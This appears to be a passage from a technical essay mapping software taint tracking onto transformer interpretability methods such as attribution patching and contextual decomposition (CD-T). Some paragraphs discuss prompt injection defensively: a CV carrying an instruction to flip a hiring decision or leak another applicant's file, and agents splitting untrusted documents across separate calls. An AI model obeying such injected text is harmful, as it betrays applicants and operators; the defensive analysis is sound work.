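Capacity measures how many outcomes an input can select, regardless of how far apart they are. It is useful to an analyst who worries about what an adversary could do with a free choice of input. A researcher comparing two particular prompts can instead use an effect size, which measures only the distance between their two outcomes.

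Applying the network of pipes to a transformer gives a correct but nearly useless bound. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most 15.6 bits, while the residual stream of GPT-2 Small has 768 coordinates at each position, which can hold 12,288 bits at 16 bits per coordinate. The narrowest point is therefore almost always the input or output text, and the bound doesn't show which heads or neurons contributed to the output. The score in bits that Štorek and colleagues compute does cover the model's internals, but only for very small perturbations.

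However, capacity carries over directly at the output of a model call. If a program accepts only "hire" or "reject" from the model in the recruitment example, the CV can control at most one bit of what happens next. It can no longer make the model leak the text of another applicant's file or set the salary through that output. But one bit is enough to get a dishonest applicant hired, so a low capacity limits the range of possible harm without making any particular outcome safe.

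One could also estimate a lower bound on the capacity by substituting different CVs and counting the distinct answers. Two different answers prove that the CV controls at least one bit. But sampling can't provide the upper bound a security analyst wants, because even if a hundred CVs produce the same answer, the next one might contain an instruction that changes it.

### Extra precision where errors concentrate

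Taint tracking labels far too much if it follows influence through every branch, but it misses real flows if it ignores branches. Jee (2016), in *On Efficiency and Accuracy of Data Flow Tracking Systems*, left branches out of libdft because following them was slow and produced many false positives. DTA++ (Kang, McCamant and colleagues, 2011) follows only the few branches where a label is most likely to be lost.

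Those branches tend to sit in code that converts data from one form to another without losing any of it:

```
if c = 'a' then out := 1
if c = 'b' then out := 2
```

The value of `out` reveals `c`, but a tracker that follows only data flow gives `out` no label. DTA++ looks for such places in advance and adds a rule for each. In eight Windows applications, including Microsoft Word, a few added rules repaired the missing labels and caused little over-tainting. Conflux, described earlier, addresses the same problem with general rules about equality tests and loops.

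Zhang and Wang's *Screen–Flag–Fix* procedure has the same shape. It scores every component with attribution patching, flags those with a high reliability score, and applies the curvature correction only to them. They also bound the total error that remains. If $\tau$ is the cut-off for flagging, then

$$\Big|\sum_i \Delta_i - \hat{\Delta}_{\text{total}}\Big| \ \le\ \tau \sum_{i\ \text{unflagged}} |\hat{\Delta}_i| \;+\; \frac{1}{6}\sum_i L_i\,\|\delta_i\|^3$$

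where $\hat{\Delta}_{\text{total}}$ is the sum of all the estimates after correction. With a cut-off of 0.3, and unflagged estimates whose sizes add up to 4, the first term is 1.2. The second depends on $L_i$, which limits how quickly the curvature changes and which a researcher can only estimate. When Zhang and Wang estimated it from three points along each change in activation, the resulting bound on the remainder held for 82% of the cases they checked in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. The left-hand side also adds up the effects of patching each component alone, which can differ from the effect of patching them all together.

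The repair carries over well enough for locating errors in transformers, but less well for correcting them. DTA++ adds a rule at a fixed place in a program, and the rule remains useful for later inputs, whereas a head flagged on one prompt may need no correction on the next. Transformers also have more errors to correct, since about one component in six had a large relative error in Pythia-410M. The correction can also fail where the flag is right. Zhang and Wang's convention flags every estimate of zero, but for a neuron that computes $\max(0, u)$ at $u = -2$, the curvature is also zero, so the correction adds nothing. Activation patching is the better second step whenever the list of flagged components is short enough.

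Adding precision in the right place requires knowing where the errors are, which developers of taint trackers often did not check. Jee surveyed nine papers on trackers susceptible to such errors and found that the papers rarely evaluated the effect on accuracy. Jee's tool, TaintMark, runs a real application on different inputs and compares the changes in its output with the labels. Applied to TaintDroid, a tracker for Android phones, it showed that several speed optimizations caused serious inaccuracies. Removing some of them would have greatly improved accuracy and slowed the system only a little. The equivalent check in interpretability is to patch a sample of components exactly, including some with low scores, before trusting the ranking on a new task.

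### Carrying one source separately

Taint trackers distinguish sources by storing sets of labels, but in a transformer these sets would soon include a label for every token. *Contextual decomposition* instead separates the sources by splitting the activations.

Murdoch, Liu and Yu introduced the method in 2018 for an older kind of language model. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, extended it to transformers under the name CD-T. They write every activation as a sum of two parts,

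$$x = \beta + \gamma$$

where $\beta$ is the tracked part, which comes from the chosen source, and $\gamma$ is the remainder. To study an attention head, they set $\beta$ to the difference between the head's output on this prompt and its average output on a set of reference prompts, and $\gamma$ to that average. Both parts then travel forward through the network together.

A matrix $W$ acts on each part separately, giving $W\beta$ and $W\gamma$. If the layer also adds a constant, the two parts share it in proportion to their sizes. For example, parts of 3 and 1 with a constant of 2 become 4.5 and 1.5.

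Attention multiplies queries by keys, so the parts mix. Hsu and colleagues count only products of tracked parts as tracked:

$$\beta_{\text{score}} = \frac{\beta_q \cdot \beta_k}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \beta_{\text{weight}} = \mathrm{softmax}(\beta_{\text{score}}), \qquad \beta_{\text{out}} = \sum_i \beta_{\text{weight},i}\;\beta_{v_i}$$

At each step, the remainder is whatever is left of the real activation, so the two parts always add up to the value the model actually computed. In that sense the method involves no approximation. What it does involve is a choice about interactions. Suppose a query of 5 contains 3 from the source, and a key of 4 contains 1 from it. Their product is 20, and three methods give three answers for the source's share:

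| Method | Share of the product | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| contextual decomposition | 3 | 3 × 1 |
| activation patching | 14 | 20 − 2 × 3 |
| attribution patching | 17 | 4 × 3 + 5 × 1 |

Contextual decomposition assigns all the interaction between the source and the remainder to the remainder. Attribution patching counts the product of the two tracked parts twice. Only activation patching predicts how removing the source changes the product. Taint tracking with sets of labels doesn't have to divide the product between the two parts, because it takes the union of their label sets.

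The published equations for the softmax can also misstate how much a head copies from a source. Suppose a head at position 3 attends to positions 1, 2 and 3 with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the source has so far affected only position 1, where it supplies 2 units of the value. The query at position 3 then has no tracked part, so all the tracked attention scores are 0. The softmax of three zeros is one third each, so the tracked output is 0.67, although the head copied 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 units. In a longer prompt, the tracked weights are spread over more positions, so the gap can be larger. This may do little harm to a ranking of sources if their scores shrink by similar amounts, but it makes the size of a source's score hard to interpret.

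To build a circuit, Hsu and colleagues look for the heads with the largest tracked share in the model's output. Those heads then become the targets, and the search moves backwards to the heads that contribute most to them. For a source $s$ and a target $t$ inside the network, the score is

$$R(s,t) = \frac{\|\beta_t\|_1}{\|\gamma_t\|_1}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of the coordinates. After each round, the algorithm removes any head whose removal improves the circuit.

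CD-T had an average AUC of 97% against circuits that researchers had found by hand for three tasks: the John and Mary task, comparing years and completing docstrings. Edge attribution patching, adapted to score heads, took about as long as CD-T and did slightly worse on the first two tasks. ACDC often took hours and did no better than CD-T on any of them. CD-T also reached a faithfulness of 1 with fewer heads than edge attribution patching on all three tasks. The circuit found by hand still did better than either method's circuit of the same size.

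Circuit size depends heavily on the task. On John and Mary, CD-T needed 0.4% of the model's heads, with each head counted separately at each position. For docstrings it needed 31.3% of the heads, and the circuit predicted the right variable on only 57% of the prompts, though the full model answers all of them correctly. Hsu and colleagues also found that a CD-T circuit is more faithful than at least 80% of random circuits, including random circuits with up to about 60% of the model's heads. They describe their circuits as "80% more faithful" than random ones, but the 80% is a share of random circuits, not a difference in faithfulness.

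The reduction from hours to seconds is relative to ACDC. Each decomposition takes about as much computation as a forward pass and covers one source, so scoring all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small against the output takes about 144 decompositions. Activation patching would need about as many forward passes. Later methods, such as RelP and GIM, also rely on hand-chosen rules but work backwards from the metric, so one pass scores every component.

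Two details weaken the parallel with separate labels. The score between heads has no sign, so it does not show whether one head supports or opposes another. And when the tracked part and the remainder have opposite signs in some coordinate, the software sets one to zero and gives the other their sum, to keep the calculation stable. If the tracked part is +5 and the remainder is −4.9, one becomes 0.1 and the other 0, which loses the cancellation that keeping the source separate was supposed to preserve. The repair therefore carries over in part. CD-T finds the important heads on small, well-studied tasks, but its tracked part is a bookkeeping quantity, not a measured effect. Hsu and colleagues tested it only on circuits made of attention heads, and they had to tune settings such as how many heads to keep in each round.

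### Removing a label for good

The last repair, sanitization, depends on a step that makes the value harmless for every input, such as a check on an array index.

Some steps in a transformer remove the same kind of information whatever the text. GPT-2's layer normalization begins by subtracting the average of a vector's coordinates, which turns (3, 5, 10) into (−3, −1, 4). Adding 2 to every coordinate gives (5, 7, 12), which normalizes to the same result. Every component of GPT-2 reads the residual stream through such a step, and so does the final matrix that produces the logits, so shifting all 768 coordinates by the same amount has no effect on the rest of the model. A tracker could safely clear the label on such a shift, but this covers only one direction out of 768, and storing information there would not reduce the training loss.

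Masks are the other exact case. Xu and colleagues give a computer-checked proof that a small change to a stretch of text cannot affect a position if no attention route connects them. With a fixed mask, this holds for large changes too, because the hidden positions never enter the computation. A position stays unlabeled only while no route connects it to the labeled text, and as the sliding window example showed, adding a few layers usually creates one.

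Erasure by a later layer does not justify clearing a signal's taint, because it is usually partial and a layer that cancels the signal on one prompt is not guaranteed to cancel it on the next. An engineer could add a step that deletes a chosen direction from the residual stream, setting its coordinate to exactly zero on every input, but this would not guarantee that the information is gone. If the model holds the same number in two coordinates, later layers can still read the other after one is deleted.

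The dependable checks run in ordinary code outside the network. Suppose a program has a model rate a review from 1 to 5 and rejects any other reply. An accepted reply cannot contain a database command or a file path, so a tracker that looks for injected text can drop the taint label, but one that tracks whether an outsider influenced the rating has to keep it. Using a second model to check whether the text is safe gives no comparable guarantee, because its output also depends on the text.

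### Why cautious labelling does not transfer

When a taint tracker cannot determine whether a value depends on the source, it can add the label anyway. This lowers precision but preserves the guarantee that an unlabelled value does not depend on the source, at least for the kinds of flow the tracker follows. The trade-off works because most programs contain many values that the source never affects. If 5 bytes of a 5,000-byte file affect a branch and a conservative tracker labels 200, its precision is only 2.5%, but it has correctly ruled out the other 4,800.

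In a transformer with ordinary attention, the same caution means labelling the answer with every input. This misses no real influence, but it uses no information about the model, so the labels would be the same whether or not the model was trained. Removing the labels of inputs that never reach the answer risks also removing the label of one that does. Calibrated pruning quantifies that risk, but only for calls that resemble the calibration data.

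Cautious labels remain useful between calls, because a program controls exactly what goes into each prompt. Suppose an agent summarizes ten documents, one of them untrusted. If it puts all ten into one prompt, every summary carries the untrusted label. If it makes ten calls that share no memory, nine of the summaries are certain to be free of that label, without any estimate of the model's behavior. Any later call that reads all ten summaries produces output with the untrusted label, so the benefit lasts only as long as the agent can act on the summaries separately.
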